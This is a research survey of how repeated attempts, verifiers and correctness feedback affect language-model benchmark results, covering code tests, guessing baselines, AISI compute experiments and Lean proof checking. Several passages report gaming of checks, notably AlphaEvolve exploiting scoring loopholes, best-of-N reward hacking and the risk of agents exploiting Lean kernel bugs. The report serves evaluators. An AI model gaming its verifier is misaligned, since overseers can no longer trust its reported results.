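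For a single task, the formula gives an accepted answer the same chance of being correct after any number of attempts. Across a whole benchmark, that chance falls as attempts increase, because later attempts go mainly to the hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

In the paper's simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them on 87 percent of attempts. The other 42 percent are hard, and it solves those on 13 percent of attempts. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 84 percent are correct. That share falls to 58 percent among tasks that need a second attempt and to 42 percent among those that need a third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts.

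The best number of attempts varied a good deal between models when the penalty for mistakes was low, and the researchers could not explain why. They also had no evidence about how large the penalty is in practice. For a misuser who can privately test an accepted answer and discard it if it fails, the penalty may be close to zero, and a long search can still be worthwhile.

### Faulty tests and unreliable selection

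A verifier can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had "flaky" tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the models' programs passed only when the items happened to come out in the order the test required. Making hundreds of attempts makes such a lucky pass more likely. The overall result was similar after the researchers removed the affected problems.

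In CodeContests, by contrast, the tests rejected some correct programs. Of the 122 problems that had Python 3 programs known to be correct, 35 had at least one such program fail the tests. Some problems allow several right answers, but their tests accept only one. Others have test inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers to mathematical word problems by majority voting, which picks the most common answer, with a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of responses, and with a combination of the two. None of these methods gained much from more attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the smaller Llama model's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, while the biggest improvement from any selection method was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Majority voting fails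 when the correct answer turns up only once in a thousand attempts, because such a rare answer can't win a vote. The reward model could have picked out a rare correct answer, but it usually didn't.

### Lucky guesses at short answers

Coverage on word problems may also include lucky guesses. The benchmark compares only the final answer, often a single number, with an answer key, so a model that makes thousands of attempts may get the right number by chance. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would have a 63 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries.

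In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested how often guessing alone would produce the right answer on MATH. Their baseline ignored the problem and listed the most common answers from the benchmark's training set. Its 1,000 guesses included the right answer for 73 percent of the problems, compared with 97 percent for 1,000 attempts by the larger Llama 3 model. Ten attempts by Llama followed by 990 guesses reached 91 percent, so most of the model's contribution came from its first ten attempts.

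All the Pythia models did worse than the list of common answers. The researchers also read ten correct answers from the largest Pythia model and found faulty reasoning in nine. The 57 percent coverage that a small Pythia model reached after 10,000 attempts is therefore weak evidence of mathematical ability.

Stronger models seem to guess less. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions that the smaller Llama model gave to school-level problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90 percent of them. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for guesses without reading the solutions. They cut off each correct solution at various points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If the success rate stayed near zero until the end and then jumped, the model had probably guessed. On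 AIME problems from 2024, 20 percent of the correct solutions by the small Qwen2.5-1.5B showed this pattern, compared with none by the much larger Qwen3-32B.

Another approach is to count an answer only if a language-model judge approves the reasoning behind it. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found that this lowered coverage by an average of 19.7 percentage points for an earlier generation of models and by only 4.1 for a current one. But the judges were unreliable, so the smaller drop doesn't establish that current models rarely guess. When the researchers changed a number in the middle of a correct solution, three judges approved 93, 98 and 92 percent of the altered solutions, about the same as for the originals. At least two of the judges were mostly responding to whether the final answer was right.

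Guessing is a much smaller problem when the answer must be long. A fifty-line program or a formal proof is very unlikely to be correct by chance, although an incorrect program may still pass weak tests. Evaluators who use multiple-choice questions or short numerical answers should compare the results with a guessing baseline before treating high coverage as a sign of ability.

### Dividing effort between attempts and checks

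A user with a fixed budget can spend it on more attempts, a better model or more checking. Iyengar compared these choices using published results from seven benchmarks and 26 models. The method, SPLIT, uses a small pilot on tasks with known answers to estimate how difficult the tasks are and how often the verifier errs, then calculates the best way to divide the budget. On new tasks, its choices came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight.

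Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget could not pay for even one attempt by the large model. The same budget paid for three attempts by a small model, which solved 36 percent of the problems. However, SPLIT needs a pilot on problems with known answers, and someone working on an unsolved problem may not have those.

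Using a verifier can lower the success rate when there is only one attempt to check. In one of the comparisons, an agent repaired bugs in software projects and a language model judged the repairs. With a single attempt per bug, discarding the repairs that the model rejected lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because some of them were correct and there were no other attempts to replace them. The best policy was to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient verifier for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

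Repeated checks would be very effective if their errors were independent. If two independent verifiers each accepted 2 percent of wrong answers, only 0.04 percent would get past both. In the example with p = 1 percent, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 34 to 96 percent. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the judges.

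Having such judges vote barely changed the success rate on MATH-500. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for correct answers, s, from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers, f, from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges agreed less often on wrong answers, and using nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 attempts to choose from. The formula for accepted answers explains the difference. For a given probability p that an attempt is correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct depends only on the ratio of s to f, so in a long search voting helps if it increases s by a larger factor than f.

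Adding tests may not catch an error that the tests share with the programs they check. *Verification Trap* (2026) had models write their own tests for choosing among 64 programs. When the task rested on a false premise, increasing the number of tests from five to 30 made almost no difference on one benchmark and only a modest difference on another, because the tests contained the same error as the programs.

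Different models also get stuck on the same problems. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, a Google model of similar size, had closely matching success rates across the MATH problems. If their failures had been independent, dividing the attempts between them would have raised the share of problems solved by about 5 percentage points over using Llama alone, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points.

### Why a harder search finds more of the verifier's flaws

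So far, false positives have limited the benefit of further attempts on a given task without reversing it. Further attempts can make the result worse when the verifier scores each candidate and the user takes the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the verifier has overrated it. With more candidates, the verifier is more likely to overrate one by a wide margin, and the user then takes that one.

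Suppose 1 percent of candidates are good and score 8 out of 10, 0.1 percent are worthless but score 10 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the rest score below 8. The user picks the candidate with the highest score. With 10 attempts, the flaw rarely comes up, and the user gets a good candidate 9.5 percent of the time. This rises to about 72 percent with 250 attempts, but falls to 37 percent with 1,000, because there is a 63 percent chance at least one candidate exploits the flaw. With 5,000, it is below 1 percent. If the user instead picked at random among all candidates scoring 8 or more, the success rate would level off at 91 percent.

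Researchers have seen this rise and fall in practice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and others in which a flawed reward model was used to choose among a language model's responses. As the number of responses grew, the true quality of the chosen one first improved and then declined. This is usually called reward hacking, although it doesn't require intent. In the numerical example, the attempts are independent and none is aimed at the flaw.

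Khattar and colleagues tested how verifier errors affect a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without breaking safety rules. At each step, a model proposed up to 75 movements, and a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each and chose the best. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator's predictions, for example by misplacing objects by about ten centimetres. Even with a rule that rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with five candidates per step to 161 with 75. The simulator had rated these movements safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

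On average, however, the search still helped. Across all 60 tasks, choosing from 75 candidates instead of using just one raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent with the faulty simulators. With an accurate simulator, the rate reached 49.8 percent. The sharp reversals came from tasks the researchers had picked to show the effect. In one, completion fell from 50 to 10 percent as the number of candidates rose from five to 75. Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with a preference for the best, recovered some of the loss, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error. Chemists who rank candidates with an imperfect simulator face the same risk.

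A search that learns from a verifier's scores can find a flaw in the verifier much sooner than independent attempts would. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, repeatedly edits a computer program and builds on the versions that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the mathematical problem. In some cases, a condition such as positivity had to hold everywhere, but the verifier tested it only at separate points, so a function could pass despite being negative between them. Once an edit that exploits such a gap scores well, later edits build on it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) also warns that a perfect score from AlphaEvolve may come from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring. Models can cheat on safety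 evaluations through the same kinds of flaw, so a high score from a long search needs a check that the search did not use.

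## What correctness feedback adds to repeated attempts

A verifier can filter finished answers, signal when to stop, or supply information for the next attempt. Suppose a model answers 12, then 15, then 12 again to a problem whose answer is 15. A verifier that only filters will pick out the 15 once the run is over. One that signals when to stop will end the run at 15, before the model returns to 12. One that reports after the first attempt that 12 is wrong lets the model rule out that answer on the next. Many experiments provide all three kinds of help at once, which makes it hard to tell what produced the gain. A misuser may have only some of them. For example, someone who can check answers only after the run has ended can filter them but cannot guide the model.

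### Separating filtering, stopping and information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) shows that who decides when to stop revising can greatly affect a model's accuracy. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to review and revise its answers to a multiple-choice test of common sense. When they used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, one round of revision cut accuracy to 38.1 percent, because it abandoned many correct answers.

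Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the effect of rejecting wrong answers from the effect of telling the model about them. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds: an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, planning how to stack blocks, and the same planning task with its words disguised. An error-free program checked every answer. In some runs, GPT-4 saw its earlier answers and was told they were wrong, with or without a description of the first error. In others, it received only the original question again until the program accepted an answer.

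| Task | One attempt | Up to 15 rounds, told only "wrong" | Up to 15 rounds, told the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised block stacking | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

On three of the four tasks, describing the error made almost no difference, and fresh attempts achieved most or all of the gain. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier. Block stacking was the exception. Describing the first error raised success from 60 to 87 percent, well above the result of 25 fresh attempts. The verifier's reliability mattered on every task. When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, it rejected 96 percent of the correct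 ones, and success fell from 16 to 2 percent.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The most extensive test of correctness feedback on recent models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, each with and without feedback. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The paper also includes earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

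| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of task | How the grader works | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | Expert-level academic questions | Language model compares the answer with a key | 5 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 | Advanced mathematics | Program checks the answer | 10 million |
| TerminalBench | 86 | Computer tasks carried out through typed commands | Unit tests | 10 million |
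| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Changes to real software projects | Unit tests | 30 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | Medical conversations | Language model applies doctors' marking criteria | 10 million |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | Separate cybersecurity challenges | Program checks the flag | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | 1 | Simulated network attack in 32 steps | Program records progress | 100 million |

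On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task in five runs under each of the two conditions. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. To save compute, the software ended a run once a language-model judge found that at least three successive submissions meant the same thing.

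Without feedback, the model received the message "Your answer has been saved" after every submission, right or wrong. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In both conditions, the software then prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. The feedback never described an error. It was only a yes or no, except on HealthBench, which awards partial credit, where it included a points score.

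### Resubmission with and without feedback

Models succeeded more often on all five benchmarks when they could resubmit, even without feedback. The table gives the increase in success from the first submission to the end of the run, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Significant effect of feedback on final success? | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
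|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | Yes | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | Yes | 4 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | No | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | No | 3 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | No | 3 / 3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models started at about 24 percent with or without feedback, but finished at about 50 percent with it and 33 percent without it. Without feedback, 98 percent of runs stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, compared with 46 percent with feedback. This suggests that feedback helped by prompting models to look for another answer when theirs was wrong. Some of the gain may also come from lucky guesses at short answers, although McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions.

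Feedback may matter less on TerminalBench and FrontierMath because the models could run commands and programs to check some of their work before submitting it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the research, reports that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models had the same tools on SWE-Bench Pro and feedback still had a significant effect there.

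Feedback may still help on the other three benchmarks, even though its effect there was not significant. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, too few to detect a modest effect. On TerminalBench, the gain was four points larger with feedback than without, but the runs with feedback seem to have started about two points lower, so their final success rate was only about two points higher. The lower start must have been chance, since the first submission comes before any feedback.

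### The hidden verifier in the "no feedback" score

The "no feedback" condition still relies on a verifier, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success if grading afterwards finds a correct answer among its submissions. The model that answered 12, 15 and 12 would get full credit, although it was never told that 15 was right and a user who took its last answer would have the wrong one. The gain of 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a gain in coverage within a run, and a user would need a verifier to benefit from it fully.

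Under this scoring rule, the grader filters the answers in both conditions. Stopping at the right moment cannot raise the score in either, because a correct answer keeps its credit whatever the model submits later. The difference of about 16 points on Humanity's Last Exam therefore measures only the effect of telling the model that its wrong answers are wrong. A verifier would probably add more than this for a user who otherwise had none, because it would also filter the answers and show when to stop.

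In a secondary analysis, McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission, which they consider closer to ordinary use. Success fell on most benchmarks, and it fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. It did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a user without a perfect verifier may still get part of the benefit.

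When any correct submission earns credit, a score also cannot fall as a run gets longer. It can fall when only the final answer counts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) kept agents working until they had used a set amount of text, then scored the result. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or declined, and the answers to many individual tasks switched back and forth between right and wrong as the budget grew. Some of this switching was due to chance, because each budget required a new run. In the same study, independent runs raised coverage, but the agents could not reliably tell which run had succeeded.

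Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express the final success rate as a product:

success rate = coverage × share of covered tasks on which the user picks a correct answer

One experiment compared ways of choosing among the same programs. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems, which made 500 cases. When the models read their own three programs and chose one, they submitted a correct program in 376 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests in the problem statement gave a correct program in 453. Most of the gap arose because the models sometimes failed to return a usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases would have recovered 61 correct answers. The example tests, which AlphaCode also used as a filter, would still have done better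 than the models' judgement, and they cost less.

### Larger token budgets and the missing cyber comparison

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much success rates rose when they gave each run a larger budget than published evaluations typically allow. The gain averaged 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, with large differences between models. It was 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

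These gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the budget grew almost eightyfold, from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On TerminalBench it grew only from 7.3 million to 10 million, so a gain of 1.3 points is fairly large. If success kept rising at that rate, a tenfold increase in budget would add about nine points. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. HealthBench is the clearest case where longer runs do not help, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

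On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, the gains were nearly the same, at 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. A model answering exam questions seems to need feedback that an answer is wrong before it can make good use of more tokens, whereas a model doing mathematics with a programming tool can keep making progress without it.

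The study cannot show which pattern cybersecurity follows, because all of its cyber runs included feedback on whether the model had completed the task. With that feedback, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and three of the five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. AISI and the security company Irregular had earlier found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on cyber tasks. AISI also reports that about 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only in runs of at least 10 million tokens, and that estimates of the length of task a model can complete also depend on the budget.

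The cyber results therefore show the combined effect of a large budget and feedback, which is why McFadyen and colleagues left the cyber benchmarks out of their analysis of feedback. An attacker who cannot tell whether an attempt has worked would gain much less from the same budget if cyber tasks resemble Humanity's Last Exam, but nearly as much if they resemble FrontierMath.

### One long run or several short ones

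An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them for one serial attempt, in which the model revises its work, or for parallel attempts, such as ten independent runs of a million tokens each. A long run gives the model time to finish a lengthy task and fix mistakes. Independent runs protect against a bad start, because a wrong idea in one run does not affect the others.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by recalculating results from their existing runs. They counted a task as solved if any run produced a correct submission within its share of the budget, so these figures also measure coverage.

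| Benchmark | Total tokens | Success with one run | Success with ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
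| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget into ten runs gave much better results on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, where the model works with files and tools over many steps, splitting helped only near the upper limit of the token budget. With fewer tokens, each of the ten runs was too short to get far.

The HealthBench gain needs some caution because the judge that marked it was noisy. On a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, it scored 17 percent of submissions more than 0.2 too high and about as many more than 0.2 too low. One high score among ten runs was enough to count as a success, so errors in the model's favour had more influence than errors against it. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of this measure. On Humanity's Last Exam the judge was far more accurate.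 It accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models, so its mistakes cannot explain a gain of 19 points.

Newer models gained less from independent restarts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although 12 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. Newer models solve more tasks in a single run, so restarts have less to add, and they seem to make better use of a long run. An evaluator who relies on many short attempts may therefore underrate the newest models on long tasks.

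*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once independent attempts bring little further gain, extra computing should go into individual answers instead. But serial work has its own risks, especially when the environment cannot be reset. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model's success rate on tasks in simulated apps fell from 48.7 percent to 34.4 percent when it reviewed its own progress every two steps.

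Dividing agents into several cooperating teams can work better than running them all independently or as one large team. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a fairly small model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, with a verifier scoring every attempt. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on ten of the tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. In their statistical model, cooperation raises the average quality of an attempt, while using separate teams makes the attempts more varied, so the verifier can pick an unusually good one.

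### Error messages and fresh starts

Many programming agents feed the output of a compiler or test suite back to the model. Researchers often compare this practice with a single attempt, which can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared it with fresh attempts instead. Three small programming models had up to eight retries at each of 378 simple Python tasks. After a failure, the model saw the task alone, the task with its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong, or all of these with the test output.

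The smallest model solved 56.6 percent of the tasks without retries and 68.8 percent when it saw its failed programs and the test output. This 12-point gain doesn't show a benefit from feedback, because a bare notice that the program was wrong also gave 68.8 percent, and fresh attempts gave 74.9 percent. When shown a failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started afresh. The largest of the three models did almost as well with test output as with fresh attempts, at 81.0 percent against 82.0 percent. Verma attributes this to its better first attempts, since staying close to them does less harm.

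Test output can still contain useful information. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) studied 290 cases in which a small model had failed a programming task eight times. Four more attempts solved 8 of them when the model saw only its failed code, 11 when it also saw generic filler text, and 26 when it saw facts from the failed tests instead of the filler. Fresh attempts, made without seeing the failed code, also solved 26. The facts offset the harm of seeing the failed code but gave the model no advantage over starting fresh. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) found much the same for one of two models that received error messages from the Lean proof checker.

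*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models struggled to make full use of even very informative feedback. The feedback came from a stronger model that could see the correct answer and explain the mistake without revealing the solution. Such feedback would rarely be available outside a test.

Planning seems to be a partial exception. Besides GPT-4's block-stacking result, *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) found that a verifier's feedback beat independent restarts by about 14 percentage points on randomly generated grids, with the same limit on the number of rounds. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings on deterministic tasks.

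It is unclear how often feedback helps the strongest models more than a fresh start. McFadyen and colleagues compared long runs with and without feedback, but they pooled both conditions when they compared one run with ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs from that pool solved 61 percent of the questions, while a single run with feedback and the same total budget solved about 50 percent. A direct test would give one group of runs feedback and another group only restarts, with the same total budget for each group.

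## Mathematics: proof checkers and scoring programs

Formal mathematics is a nearly ideal setting for a verifier loop. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, and it is free to download, so someone working at home can use the same verifier as a professional tester. Results in this field therefore show what a loop can do when the verifier is accurate and available.

### What Lean certifies

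Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or a model first states it using precise definitions, most of which come from a shared library called Mathlib. They then write a series of commands for steps such as splitting the problem into cases or solving an inequality. Lean translates the commands into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every one. If a step fails, Lean gives the line number, an error message and often the goal that still needs a proof.

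The kernel can contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that several turned up in Lean's kernel and in similar checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner had not seen one try without being explicitly told to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

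Even a perfect kernel establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. Suppose a model proves that every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square. Lean will accept the proof, because no such number exists and so there are no exceptions. The contradiction is obvious here, but a long list of technical assumptions can hide one. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. For instance, Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero, so a formula can be true in Lean but undefined in ordinary mathematics.

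*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on theorems that look like nonsense but that Lean accepts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained what the theorems meant almost perfectly, yet it predicted 96 percent of the time that Lean would reject them. The best predictor, GPT-5.5, was right only 58 percent of the time. A model can therefore help to judge what a statement means, but it can't replace running Lean. When Yuan and colleagues wrote formal statements for their benchmark, they used Lean to confirm that each one compiled, and a second model and two experts to confirm that it matched the original problem.

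In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions for examining AI-written Lean code. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the Lean version of the theorem mean the same as the original? Do the files compile? Do they prove exactly the theorem the author stated? Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

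Buzzard's post followed OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who checked only whether the code compiled would have overestimated how much of the paper had been verified.

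A correct Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that reports such a mismatch for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In that case, Lean's acceptance of the proof is no evidence that the written argument is sound.

### Feedback in formal proving

Lean's error messages are detailed, so formal proving is a good test of whether feedback helps a model more than another attempt alone would. In *OProver*, David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to revise failed proofs. In each round, the model receives the theorem, similar proofs from a database, its latest failed proof and Lean's error messages. The researchers measured pass@32 with this procedure and again with only the first round, which removes the feedback.

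| Benchmark | Problems | 8B model: with / without feedback | 32B model: with / without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (school competitions) | 244 | 91.8% / 87.7% | 93.3% / 88.4% |
| ProverBench (competition and undergraduate) | 325 | 56.0% / 50.6% | 58.2% / 52.0% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 186 | 31.9% / 22.4% | 33.2% / 25.8% |
| MathOlympiadBench (recent competitions) | 360 | 21.7% / 15.8% | 22.8% / 16.5% |
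| PutnamBench (university competition) | 672 | 9.0% / 5.7% | 11.3% / 7.0% |

Both models gained the most percentage points on ProofNet, but their largest relative gains were on PutnamBench, the hardest benchmark, where feedback raised the share of solved problems by more than half.

These figures probably overstate the value of the error messages, because a try with feedback can include many rounds and a try without it only one. A second experiment was fairer because it fixed the total number of proofs that the model could write. Given a medium or large budget, both models did best with runs of 16 rounds on four of the five benchmarks, even though this left fewer independent runs. The exception was PutnamBench, where each run is unlikely to succeed and runs of 16 rounds left too few fresh starts. With 256 proofs in total, the 32B model solved 11.3 percent of the PutnamBench problems in runs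 of eight rounds and 10.7 percent in runs of 16.

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested two inexpensive general-purpose models on the 244 MiniF2F theorems without training them further. Its system first makes five independent attempts at each theorem. If all five fail, it searches for up to ten rounds, writing six candidates in each. The search keeps the steps that Lean accepted before the first error and can continue from the goal that Lean reports at that point.

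| Procedure | Theorems proved, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Theorems proved, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 136 (55.7%) | 118 (48.4%) |
| Five attempts | 175 (71.7%) | 149 (61.1%) |
| Five attempts, then one round of search | 204 (83.6%) | 189 (77.5%) |
| Five attempts, then up to ten rounds | 212 (86.9%) | 202 (82.8%) |
| The same ten rounds, with failed proofs and error messages hidden from the model | 208 (85.2%) | 197 (80.7%) |

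The full loop raised the success rate above that of a single attempt by 31 percentage points for Haiku and 34 for Luna. Four extra attempts account for about half of Haiku's gain and more than a third of Luna's. Rounds of search after the first added 8 theorems for Haiku and 13 for Luna. Showing the model its failed proofs and the error messages added 4 and 5. This last effect is small, and repeated runs of the full system differed by up to two theorems.

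Acharya and colleagues did not test the models with 60 more fresh attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain from searching came simply from writing more proofs. Some of the gain clearly came from Lean's detailed output. Of the 37 proofs that the search added for Haiku, 10 needed no further writing by the model, as did 17 of the 53 added for Luna. A fixed program completed these from rejected proofs using standard commands, often by replacing a single failed step. These near misses would have been lost if the verifier had reported only pass or fail. The whole procedure cost less than one cent per theorem.

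### Separating the error message from the failed proof

Li and Li directly compared repair with fresh attempts. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised one, on MiniF2F problems selected for being difficult for Qwen3.6-27B. For each problem, they took one failed proof by the model being tested and varied how much of it they showed the model. The table gives the number of problems each model solved in four tries.

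| What the model saw besides the theorem | Qwen (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier proof had failed | 33 | 35 |
| As above, plus the error message | 41 | 30 |
| As above, but with a similar error message from another problem | 47 | 32 |
| The instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
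| The instruction, notice, failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |
| The instruction, notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

No form of feedback clearly worked better than a plain retry. Showing the models their own failed proofs hurt their results most, apparently because the models tended to repeat those proofs. Qwen copied the failed proof exactly in 17 percent of its tries, and DeepSeek-Prover in 61 percent. Showing them a failed proof of another theorem did not have this effect, so the extra text was not the problem.

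The error message offset most of the harm to Qwen, mainly when it was about syntax from an older version of Lean. It did not help DeepSeek-Prover. When the models could not see the failed proof, an error message from another problem worked about as well as the right one, which suggests that the message's content contributed little.

Longer runs gave a similar result. On 11 problems per model, Qwen's success rate after 64 attempts was 63 percent with fresh attempts and 45 percent when its prompt included its earlier proofs and their errors. With so few problems, that gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover's rates were 75 percent with fresh attempts and 25 percent with repair, a gap too wide to be due to chance. Qwen also had to process about 9,100 input tokens per repair attempt, compared with 115 per fresh attempt.

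The experiment also showed that a proof checker can understate a model's ability. Thirty of the problems used a notation for sums that newer versions of Mathlib no longer support, so Lean rejected all 6,360 attempts at them. Excluding these problems does not change Li and Li's conclusions about single repairs, but an evaluator who missed the fault would have recorded that neither model could solve them.

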